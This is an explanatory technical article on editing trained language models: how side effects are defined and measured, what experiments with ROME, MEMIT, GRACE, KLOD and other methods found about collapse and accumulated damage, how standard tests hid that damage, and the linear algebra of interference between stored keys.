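# Provable limits on the side effects of editing a trained model

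## What is a model edit, and what would a bound on its side effects say?

Model editing means changing a trained neural network so that it gives a new answer or drops a behaviour, while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. Most of the work concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard example. A GPT model continues the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The paper's method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix in the middle of the network so that the model continues with "Paris" instead. The new fact is deliberately false because a model gives a false answer little probability before the edit, so if the answer appears afterwards, the edit caused it.

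People edit models because they go out of date and retraining is slow and expensive. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained in 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. A simple fix is to train a little more on the corrected example alone, but this tends to overfit, so the correction fails to carry over to other wordings and unrelated answers change. Mixing in the original training data protects unrelated answers better, but it requires access to that data, and in the paper's experiments the correction still carried over poorly.

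Edits can change more than facts. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) edit moral judgements, for instance by making a model associate cheating on an exam with creativity instead of dishonesty. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) start from the edits that safety researchers make to remove a dangerous capability or enforce a refusal.

### Scope, reliability, generality and locality

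Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, divide all possible inputs in two. The scope of an edit is the set of inputs on which the answer is supposed to change, and everything else is out of scope. Write f for the original model, f′ for the edited one, xₑ for the input used to make the edit and yₑ for the new answer. A good edit then has three properties:

- Reliability: f′(xₑ) = yₑ. The edited model gives the new answer on the input used to make the edit.
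- Generality: f′(x) = yₑ for every x that rewords xₑ.
- Locality: f′(x) = f(x) for every x outside the scope.

*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) similarly uses "for every" in its definitions of generality and locality. Experiments measure an average instead. Yao and colleagues measure locality as the share of out-of-scope test prompts on which the original and edited models agree, whereas a proof would have to cover every out-of-scope prompt. Some papers call reliability "efficacy", generality "paraphrase" and locality "specificity".

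An edit's scope includes more than rewordings. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France. The formula for generality above is too narrow to cover this, because the right new answer about the country is "France", not "Paris". In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the term ripple effect for the other facts that a model has to add, change or delete once an edit changes one fact. They call the number of such facts the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because many other facts, such as which country the Colosseum is in, have to change too.

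They illustrate six tests with a milder edit, which gives the singer Prince a new sibling. Four of the tests check for changes that ought to happen. The new sibling should have Prince as a sibling, and the alias Prince Roger Nelson should gain the same sibling. Facts that depend on the edited one should also change, such as the professions of Prince's siblings or the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The other two tests check for damage, since Prince's existing siblings and his mother should stay the same.

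It is not always easy to decide which outputs an edit should change. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location in the model does not change what the model gives as Seattle's iconic landmark. That unchanged answer counts as good locality if the edit's scope is limited to rewordings, but as a failed edit if the scope includes ripple effects.

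Locality alone is easy to achieve, because an edit that does nothing has perfect locality. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual edits, includes three unedited models as a baseline, and they score 100 on locality and between 30 and 44 on reliability. GRACE is a less obvious case. It keeps corrections in a side table and applies one when the model's internal representation is close enough to a stored entry. On GPT-2 XL, it scored 99.7 on reliability and 99.99 on locality. But its generality was 28.0, the same as the unedited model's, so the edits worked on practically nothing except the prompts used to make them.

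Mazzia and colleagues mention a cruder method that practitioners sometimes prefer, a hand-written rule that overrides the model on problem inputs. A rule that fires on one exact string is provably local because it leaves every other input unaffected, but it fails on any paraphrase. A locality bound is therefore informative only alongside scores for reliability and generality. The way these scores are combined can also change which method ranks higher. GRACE scores higher than ROME on GPT-2 XL, 75.9 to 74.9, by the plain average that Chen and colleagues report. The geometric mean, which *HoReN* (2026) uses as its overall score, penalises a single low score more heavily and would put ROME ahead, 68.3 to 65.4.

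### The parts of a transformer that an edit touches

Nearly all of these methods edit transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, describe it as the main pathway through the network, which every module reads from and writes back to. In a simplified version of the notation that Meng and colleagues use, the vector at one token after layer l is

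h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP's first matrix expands the vector, a non-linear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix W brings the result back to the width of the stream.

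ROME and its relatives change W. The expanded vector that enters W is called the key, k, and the vector that comes out is called the value, v, so v = Wk. This reading of an MLP goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In their slightly different version, each hidden neuron has one fixed key, its weights in the first matrix, and one fixed value, its weights in the second. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and asked people to inspect the texts that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, such as text that ends in a time range.

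Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole vector of activations as the key, so there are infinitely many possible keys. This is the sense of "key" that matters for bounds. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they average the key at the last token of the landmark's name over 50 short random prefixes. They then search for a value that makes the model produce "Paris" and use a closed-form formula to change W so that it maps the averaged key to that value.

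Facts may not actually be stored in such places. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the key–value picture as only "one interpretation" of the layer. Benz and colleagues applied the tracing technique that ROME uses to choose a layer to prompts about the Eiffel Tower's city, and it pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. A bound doesn't depend on where facts are stored, because W maps every k to Wk whatever k stands for, and one can prove things about that map.

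The same arithmetic causes the side effects, because every token of every prompt passes through the same W. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so the key for one landmark will normally share active neurons with the keys for many other things.

Changing few weights is therefore different from changing few behaviours. A locality bound is about behaviour, although Benz and colleagues use "locality" for an edit confined to few parameters and "specificity" for one that changes few facts. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix W holds about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights, less than 1%. Yet when Benz and colleagues used a single ROME edit to change China's location to Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose about fifty-fold. Conversely, shuffling the hidden neurons in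 an MLP, and moving their weights in both matrices to match, changes nearly every weight in the layer but leaves the output exactly the same.

### What a bound has to state

A locality bound is a proved upper limit on how much, or how often, a model's behaviour changes outside the edit's scope. Stating one means choosing which inputs it covers, which quantity it limits, how certain it is to hold and how many edits it allows for.

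Ideally the inputs would be everything outside the edit's scope. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that this set is enormous or even infinite, so experimenters fix a narrower range in advance. Meng and colleagues built the dataset CounterFact with ten "neighbourhood" prompts per edit, about subjects that share the old answer (other things in Seattle, say), because they found that randomly chosen facts detected damage poorly. Proofs can cover a wider variety of input sets. Uddin and colleagues compare existing certificates by the inputs they cover, which range from a finite list of prompts, through probability distributions and continuous regions, to all the inputs of a very small domain.

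A bound can limit the change in the vector that a layer returns, the probabilities of the next token, the top answer, or a behaviour such as refusing a request. Ripa and Davies first measured locality by exact agreement between the original and edited models, and every editing method got the same score. When they switched to the absolute difference in probability, they found small average gaps of 0.0004 for ROME and 0.0027 for IKE, which edits by adding examples to the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. This average can stay small even if the outputs for a few prompts change completely.

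Accuracy is a worse measure of side effects because gains can hide losses. Mazzia and colleagues define "drawdown" as the relative loss of accuracy on a test set, so an edit that breaks fifty correct answers and fixes fifty wrong ones has a drawdown of zero. The locality score in *HoReN* avoids this by comparing the edited model's tokens with the original model's instead of with the correct answers. BlockCert, a method that attaches certificates to weight edits, bounds how far outputs move on a recorded set of prompts. Uddin and colleagues object to relying on the distance between outputs, because a large movement can leave the targeted skill intact and a small one can still do collateral damage.

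A limit may hold always or with a stated probability. Probability can describe both how often behaviour changes on random prompts and how confident a sample allows us to be in that rate.

The number of edits matters because people also apply edits in batches or one after another. A bound for a sequence depends on which earlier model the edited model is compared with. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires each edited model to agree with the model just before it on prompts outside the edit's scope, whereas *HoReN* compares the model after the last edit with the original. Small changes between consecutive models can add up, so if each edit may change the answer on 0.1% of prompts, simple addition allows changes on 10% of prompts after a hundred edits. After a thousand, it allows changes on every prompt, and the bound no longer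 excludes anything.

### One edit, four claims

Suppose someone edits a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, and claims that the edit is local, meaning that the model's top answers to other prompts have not changed. They may have run 1,000 test prompts and found that each got the same answer as before the edit. That result is certain and repeatable, but it covers only those 1,000 prompts. The model could now answer "Paris" to a question about Pike Place Market that was not among them.

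They may instead mean that answers rarely change on prompts from some distribution, such as the questions that visitors put to a travel site. This claim also covers prompts nobody has tried. If the tester drew the 1,000 prompts at random from those questions and saw no change, the rate of change is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A site with a million questions a day could still have up to 3,000 changed answers daily, and all of them could concern Seattle. The claim also doesn't hold for questions from a different distribution. Uddin and colleagues point out that jailbreaks, prompts crafted to defeat safety training, succeed on inputs outside the distribution that training and evaluation covered.

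A proof over a region holds for every input vector in that region, so an attacker can't find an exception there. For example, it might show that the answer stays "Seattle" for every input vector within a fixed distance of the vectors that encode "Pike Place Market is in the city of". But the vocabulary is finite, so real text occupies isolated points in that space, and a small region can contain infinitely many vectors but perhaps only one sentence. Neither a region proof nor a low rate of change on a distribution implies the other. Uddin and colleagues get wider coverage on their small networks by proving claims for all token sequences together with a ball of nearby vectors.

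The strongest claim is that the answer is unchanged everywhere outside the scope. It implies each of the weaker claims, provided their inputs also lie outside the scope. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows more than 10^4,800 different inputs. Nobody can check them one by one, so the proof has to rely on the structure of the network. The claim also requires an exact boundary for the scope. A test list or a region can leave out doubtful cases, but here someone has to decide whether each one is in scope, such as whether an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should change the answer to "What should a tourist see in Seattle?"

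## What side effects have experiments found?

Researchers have found that an edited model may get a few facts about the edited subject wrong or, at the other extreme, lose the ability to write a sentence. Almost all of these experiments edited facts in open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The most dramatic early result came largely from a coding error, but other damage went unnoticed for years because the usual tests were too easy to pass.

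### Collapse after a single edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to apply each of CounterFact's roughly 22,000 edits to a fresh copy of the model, then measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Most edits barely changed it. But 85 edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, each raised perplexity from 50 to above 1,000. Perplexity also exceeded 1,000 after 77 of the edits to GPT-2 XL and 21 of those to Llama-2 7B. The worst-affected copy of GPT-J fell from 75% to 52%, close to chance, on PIQA, a two-way multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 61% to zero on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. One edit that made GPT-J produce gibberish inserted the true and harmless fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

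Locality scores can miss a model's collapse. When Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft, the model collapsed but still got a perfect locality score. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto got a locality score of zero, although the model's perplexity and PIQA score barely changed. They attribute these misleading scores to the small number of test prompts and to a task in which the model completes only a few tokens. They also suspect that earlier researchers overlooked the collapses by averaging over many edits.

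In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, the same group (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced the collapse to a mismatch between ROME's formula and its released code. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently reports the same mismatch. The formula divides the weight change by a number that depends on the subject's key, averaged over random prefixes, but in one place the code used the subject's key with no text before it. The two keys are normally similar. But GPT-2 XL and GPT-J give the first token of any prompt a very unusual key, so the two keys differ greatly when the subject is a single word at the start of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the divisor averaged 9.6 for normal edits and 0.04 for the ones that caused collapse, which made the weight change hundreds of times larger.

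With the averaged key in both places, the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's former collapse cases was 70.7, against 68.8 for the unedited model. But only 5% of those edits now worked on the original prompt, although all of them worked when random text came before it. Llama-2's collapse cases also disappeared. Their subjects all end in a full stop, and nobody has explained why.

So the finding that one ROME edit can destroy a model is mostly of historical interest. It still matters to anyone who wants a locality bound, because a proof about the published formula would not have covered the code people were running.

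### Damage that accumulates

Correcting the code did not make long runs of edits safe. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. It measured performance on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, such as arithmetic word problems, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Scores gradually fell as ROME edits accumulated. They also mostly fell as the batch size grew with MEMIT, a method related to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers and can make many edits at once. The worst method was KN, which alters individual neurons that seem to hold a fact. A single KN edit reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task.

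Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting, in which each edit changes the weights more than necessary. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the entries of the update that are largest relative to the existing weights and sets the rest to zero. It reduced the damage while keeping over 94% of the editing performance.

How fast the damage builds up depends on the method and on the facts being edited. In the *Butterfly Effect* experiments, Yang and colleagues also applied 107 edits in a row to Llama-2 7B. With ordinary ROME edits, the model's PIQA score fell from 78.5% to 78.0%. MEMIT did more damage, lowering PIQA to 70.7% and accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 18.6% to 1.2%. MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, left the model scoring close to chance.

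Most methods fail after a thousand sequential edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested the corrected version of ROME and five other methods on Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. A single edit left most unrelated answers unchanged. After 1,000 edits, though, the models edited with ROME answered about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly, and locality was below 3% on all three models. Locality averaged 21% over all methods, but about 4% without GRACE, the side-table method. GRACE scored 100% on locality and about 2% on reliability.

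This result seems to conflict with *Rebuilding ROME*, in which corrected ROME made 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J and kept most of its editing performance. The two experiments used different models, facts and tests, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. MEMIT does better when the edits are made in one batch, but no method that Yang and colleagues tested in batches reached 30% reliability on 1,000 edits. New edits also overwrite old ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, the first batch worked well at first but deteriorated sharply as later batches were added.

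### Which facts change

It is hard to know every fact a real language model held before an edit. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* by training small GPT-2-style models on an invented world of 200 entities and 50 relations. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, the way "Space Needle, located in, Seattle" does. They then edited facts with ROME and checked the others.

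All six models kept their answers 99% to 100% of the time for facts with the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject, but only 17% to 57% of the time for other facts about the same subject. Similarly, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris would leave Pike Place Market in Seattle but could well change the model's answer about who designed the Space Needle. This makes sense because ROME takes its key from the subject, so other prompts about that subject produce a similar key as input to the edited matrix.

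It also exposes a weakness in CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, which cover only other subjects, where Takahashi and colleagues found hardly any damage. Real names span several tokens and have richer meanings than the invented ones, so the split between the edited subject and other subjects may be less clear in practice. Even so, a locality test for ROME should include other facts about the edited subject.

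The size of the change in the edited layer's output was a poor predictor of whether the model's answers changed. In one 24-layer model, the edit moved that output by an average of 5.9 for facts about the same subject as the edited fact and 4.7 for facts with the same relation. The model kept its answers for 17% of the same-subject facts and 99.8% of the same-relation facts.

Takahashi and colleagues looked for properties that predict damage, with mixed success:

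- Subject: in the three models whose graph had a few highly connected entities, as real knowledge does, editing a better-connected subject did more harm (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94). Part of this may be simple arithmetic, since a subject with more facts has more to lose. The correlation was weak, around 0.3, where connections were spread evenly.
- Relation: among facts about the edited subject, those that changed had relations more similar to the edited one, in all six models.
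- Object: they report that facts were more fragile when their objects sat in crowded parts of the model's representation space. The differences were mostly tiny, though, and in one model they went the other way.

They also report more "distortion" in the facts that changed, meaning the final representation moved further for a given movement of the subject's representation. This nearly restates that those facts changed.

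A natural idea for limiting side effects is to find the layer that stores a fact and edit only that layer. ROME's default layer came from causal tracing, which corrupts the subject in the prompt and checks which internal vectors restore the right answer when reset to their original values. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at several layers and compared the edit's success with the tracing result at that layer.

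The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, the only one they tried where ROME's average success was 96% or lower. When they varied the goal, for instance erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tried other editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. Tracing also added little when they scored edits by their effect on neighbouring facts. Tracing may still show where information flows during a normal run, but an editor can't use it to choose which layer to change or to find where a change will do the least harm.

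### How the usual tests hid the damage

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues studied why editing methods with near-perfect published scores do so badly on ordinary question answering. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard datasets and used six methods to correct answers that models had got wrong. The methods averaged about 96% reliability on the tests usual in editing papers, but only 39% when the edited models had to answer in the normal way. Scores also dropped on older benchmarks, to 44% on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and 56% on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

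The usual test is lenient in four ways. It repeats the exact prompt used for the edit, with no instructions or other text around it. It uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct previous tokens instead of its own. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert", it still gets "Wilhelm" as context for the next token. The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and gives credit for each matching token.

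Yang and colleagues removed these advantages in controlled experiments on Llama-3 8B, using 3,000 of the questions. Reliability, in per cent, fell as follows as the changes were added one after another. FT-M is fine-tuning restricted to part of the model, and WISE keeps new facts in a separate memory.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
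| With a task instruction in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

How much of a model's output a test checks matters for measuring side effects as well as reliability. Many edited models gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One answered that Mary Kom was the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, as the edit required, but then falsely described her as the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. A test that checks the output only up to "Mary Kom" would count this edit as a success and miss the false claim.

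Teacher forcing inflates locality scores too. After 1,000 edits with WISE, Llama-3 8B scored 74% on locality under the usual teacher-forced test and 10% when it generated its own answers.

The tests also lack prompts where the new answer would be wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with each of nine methods. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. They then negated the test prompts by adding one word, as in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". With MEMIT on Llama-3, the model gave the new answer to 98% of the ordinary prompts from a version of CounterFact, and to 69% of the negated ones, where that answer is wrong. On ZsRE the figures were 96% and 87%. After edits made with the negated sentence, the model gave the answer that the edit had denied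 to 82% of the ordinary CounterFact prompts.

In another test, the edited models had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5 produced the new answer 93% of the time but judged the corresponding statement true only 37% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these edits link the subject's name to the new word, largely regardless of the words in between. The evidence for some such shortcut is good, but their claim that every method fails on every dataset is too strong, because on a fourth dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3 gave the new answer to negated prompts only 4% to 8% of the time. Their main results also leave out the unedited models. If those already tend to say "French" after "is not", part of the failure comes from the model rather than the edit. Negated prompts still belong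 in a locality test, since they share nearly every word with the edited prompt but call for a different answer.

### Shifts that leave the top answer in place

Even a test with the right prompts can miss damage if it only compares top answers. Suppose a model completes "Pike Place Market is in the city of" with "Seattle" 90% of the time and "Paris" 1% of the time before an edit, and 50% and 41% of the time afterwards. The top answer is the same, so the edit passes. But most chat products sample their answers from the model, so their users would now get "Paris" about two times in five. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions is about 0.49.

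The usual CounterFact score is even less sensitive than a comparison of top answers, because it only measures whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3 8B in one batch. The usual score fell only from 89.3 to 87.7, but the edited model's most probable next token matched the original's on only 77% of the unrelated prompts. The average KL divergence was 0.43, close to the value in the Seattle example.

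On ZsRE, the usual score rose from 38.6 to 43.3, although top-token agreement with the original model was only 46%. One reason for the discrepancy is that the score is based on the dataset's answers instead of the original model's. Liu and colleagues checked 2,000 of the dataset's answers and found that only about a third were consistent with Llama-3's output before any edit.

Better measures also change which methods look good. RECT, the remedy for lost abilities, barely differed from plain MEMIT in this comparison, with 76.9% agreement against 76.8%, although RECT is mainly meant for edits made in sequence. AlphaEdit, which is designed to confine its changes to directions that other facts don't use, nearly matched MEMIT on the usual CounterFact score but had a higher KL divergence, 0.63.

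Mitchell and colleagues compared whole distributions in 2021 by averaging the KL divergence, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed KL divergence as a measure of locality in 2023. Such comparisons have become more common this year. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds KL divergence and the overlap between the most probable tokens to the standard locality score. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about removing memorised text, measures KL divergence on random contexts.

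*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) builds the comparison into the editing method. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the new answer's probability towards 100%, and the training objective doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. KLOD stops pushing once the new answer reaches a set probability, 85% in the main experiments. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens at the answer's position, and any change in the model's predictions earlier in the sentence.

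After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B, two fine-tuning methods had made almost every edit successfully (reliability of about 99.8%) but changed nearly every unrelated prediction (locality of just under 2%). KLOD had reliability of 99.7% and locality of 44.8%, and it cut the average KL divergence at the answer on unrelated prompts from about 10 to 1.1. Its generality was lower, at 47% compared with 56% and 58% for the other two methods. Raising the target probability to nearly 100% increased KLOD's generality to 62% but cut its locality to 19%.

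This is a large improvement, but it still leaves more than half of the unrelated predictions changed. On ZsRE, locality was 86% after 3,000 edits and about 60% after 150,000. KLOD's penalties apply only to the sentences used for the edits, so the method does not directly control the model's behavior on other prompts. Jeong and colleagues hoped that the benefit would carry over to those prompts, and their measurements indicate that it partly does.

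### What such experiments can establish

A single counterexample refutes a claim that an edit changes nothing outside its scope, and these experiments produced thousands. They can also refute a general claim about a method, as long as the method itself is at fault rather than one implementation of it.

Experiments can also estimate average damage, but only for the kinds of prompts and facts they use. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, agreement with the original model was 77% on unrelated prompts from one benchmark and 46% on those from another.

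Rare, severe failures are harder to estimate. About 0.35% of the CounterFact edits made GPT-2 XL collapse under the original ROME code. Someone who tested 100 random CounterFact edits would have had a 70% chance of seeing no collapse, and could have honestly reported that ROME was safe. Yang and colleagues found the collapses because they ran every edit in the dataset and looked at the worst results instead of the average. They did not test edits outside CounterFact.

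## What can be calculated exactly when the edited layer is linear?

The layer that ROME changes returns Wk for every key k, so changing W to W + Δ changes the layer's output by exactly Δk. This formula gives the effect on every key the layer could receive, whereas testing covers only the keys tried. It applies only to the layer's output, because later layers transform that output before the model answers.

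### The ROME update

Suppose an edit should make the layer return the value vₑ for the key kₑ. The layer currently returns Wkₑ, so the required change is δ = vₑ − Wkₑ. Many weight changes D satisfy Dkₑ = δ. ROME uses the one that minimizes the sum of squared changes to the values at the layer's stored keys.

Call the stored keys k₁ to kₙ and let C be the sum of their outer products, k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₙkₙᵀ. The problem is then to minimise

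‖Dk₁‖² + … + ‖Dkₙ‖², subject to Dkₑ = δ.

This is ordinary least squares with one constraint. Introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to D to zero. The result is DC = Λkₑᵀ, so D = ΛkₑᵀC⁻¹, provided C has an inverse. The constraint fixes Λ, because Dkₑ = Λ(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ) has to equal δ. Therefore

D = δ kₑᵀC⁻¹ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

This is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

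Meng and colleagues instead assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the stored keys and values, and they look for the best fit that also includes the new pair. They get the same formula, but the derivation above doesn't need the assumption about training. Nobody has a list of a model's stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying C by a constant leaves D unchanged, so an average over a sample works as well as a sum.

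### The interference coefficient

To find out what the edit does to any other key k, multiply D by k:

Dk = p(kₑ, k) δ, where p(kₑ, k) = (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) study this number p, the interference coefficient, in *Knowledge in Superposition*. The edit moves every value along the same direction δ, and p is the change at key k as a fraction of the change at the edited key. It is 1 at the edited key, 0 at a key whose value doesn't change, and negative where the value moves the opposite way.

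One can read p as the overlap between two keys after "whitening", a rescaling by C^(−1/2) that spreads the stored keys equally in all directions. The coefficient isn't symmetric, because its denominator involves only the edited key. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Hu and colleagues found coefficients of 0.94 and 0.82 for the same pair of subjects, Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1, depending on which one came first. If the edited key is short after whitening, the denominator is small and the edit does more damage elsewhere. The collapses under the original ROME code happened because it mixed two versions of kₑ in this denominator.

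Computing p for a given list of keys takes one inner product per key. For any key k, listed or not, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the absolute value of p to at most the whitened length of k divided by the whitened length of kₑ. This is a locality bound for the layer, but a weak one. If k has the same whitened length as kₑ, the bound allows a coefficient of 1, which means that the whole edit could appear at k.

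An edit can also change other facts about the edited subject, which is where Takahashi and colleagues found most of the damage. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the key that ROME edits, at the last token of "The Space Needle", is identical whether the prompt continues "is located in" or "was designed by". No choice of D can separate the two prompts, so only the choice of the value vₑ can protect the other facts. When Meng and colleagues search for a value that produces "Paris", they also penalise changes in the model's predictions after a prompt such as "Space Needle is a".

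For example, suppose a layer stores three two-dimensional keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and we edit the first. The matrix C then has 1.5 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it, and C⁻¹ has 0.75 on its diagonal and −0.25 off it. The denominator kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ is therefore 0.75. The table gives the fraction of the edit's change that reaches each key, both for this update and for a simpler one that ignores C and uses plain inner products.

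| Key | ROME update | Update that ignores C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.33 | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Sum of squares over the two other keys | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The simpler update does not affect the second key, because that key is at right angles to the first, but the third key gets 71% of the change. ROME damages the second key somewhat to reduce the damage to the third. This lowers total squared interference from 1/2 to 1/3, the minimum for any change to this matrix that makes the same edit.

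### Why some interference is unavoidable

The total can't reach zero in this example because the second and third keys point in different directions and therefore span the plane. A weight change that leaves the values for both keys unchanged must send both keys to zero. Because the change is linear, it then sends every vector in the plane to zero, including the first key, so the weight change must be zero.

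The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If the remaining keys span the space, only a zero update leaves the values at all of them unchanged. This holds for any change to W, not only ROME's rank-one updates. ROME needs C to be invertible, so the keys from which it estimates C must span the space. Therefore, an edit that changes the value at a key outside this sample of keys also changes the value at one or more keys in it.

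Hu and colleagues describe this in terms of superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap. In d dimensions, at most d keys can be at right angles to one another after whitening. If a layer stores at most d keys and they are linearly independent, each can be edited without affecting the rest. If it stores more than d, some edits must affect other keys.

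The least-squares solution also shows how large the side effects must be. Write s for the denominator kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ. The squared coefficients over all the stored keys sum to 1/s. If kₑ is itself a stored key, it contributes 1 to that sum, and the others contribute 1/s − 1. In the example s is 0.75, so 1/s − 1 = 1/3, as in the table. No change to W that produces δ at kₑ can make this total smaller. It is a lower limit on damage, whereas a locality bound is an upper limit, so it restricts how tight a locality bound can be.

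For random keys the limit takes a simple form. Suppose the layer stores n random keys of length 1 in d dimensions, with n larger than d. The n values of s, one for each stored key, always add up to d, so they average d/n, and for random keys they all lie close to that average. The total squared interference from one edit is then about n/d − 1, shared among n − 1 other keys. The mean square per key is therefore about (1 − d/n)/d, and the root-mean-square interference is

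√((1 − d/n)/d) times the edit's change.

With d = 4,096 and n/d = 2.1, the typical interference is 1.1%. An update that ignored C would give 1/√d, or 1.6%, so correcting for C removes a little over a quarter of the interference. This benefit shrinks toward zero as n grows.

The change at each of the other keys is only about 1.1% of the intended change, but there are about 8,600 keys, so the squared changes add up to 1.1 times the square of the intended change. Whether such small changes alter any answers depends on the rest of the network. The spanning argument proves that the edit must change some other stored value, but not that it must change any other answer. It also doesn't apply when an editor protects only some of the keys, as null-space editing does with its projected updates.

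### How much keys overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues measured how real keys, which aren't random, overlap. They chose 128 CounterFact facts that all their models could complete, took the key at the last token of each subject and computed p for every pair. They did this for every layer of eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B, and found non-zero values of p in all of them.

The distribution of p had a tall, narrow peak at zero and long tails, so most pairs of facts barely interfere, and a few interfere strongly. The angles between whitened keys in Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B clustered around 90 degrees in a distribution of the same shape. Without whitening, there was no such pattern.

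They summarise each distribution by its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are relative to the overall spread. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size and to fall in later layers, and they conclude that larger models have less superposition. The heat maps of p for larger models do look cleaner. But kurtosis is an awkward measure of interference, because it also rises when a few very large coefficients, the ones an editor should worry about, account for more of the total.

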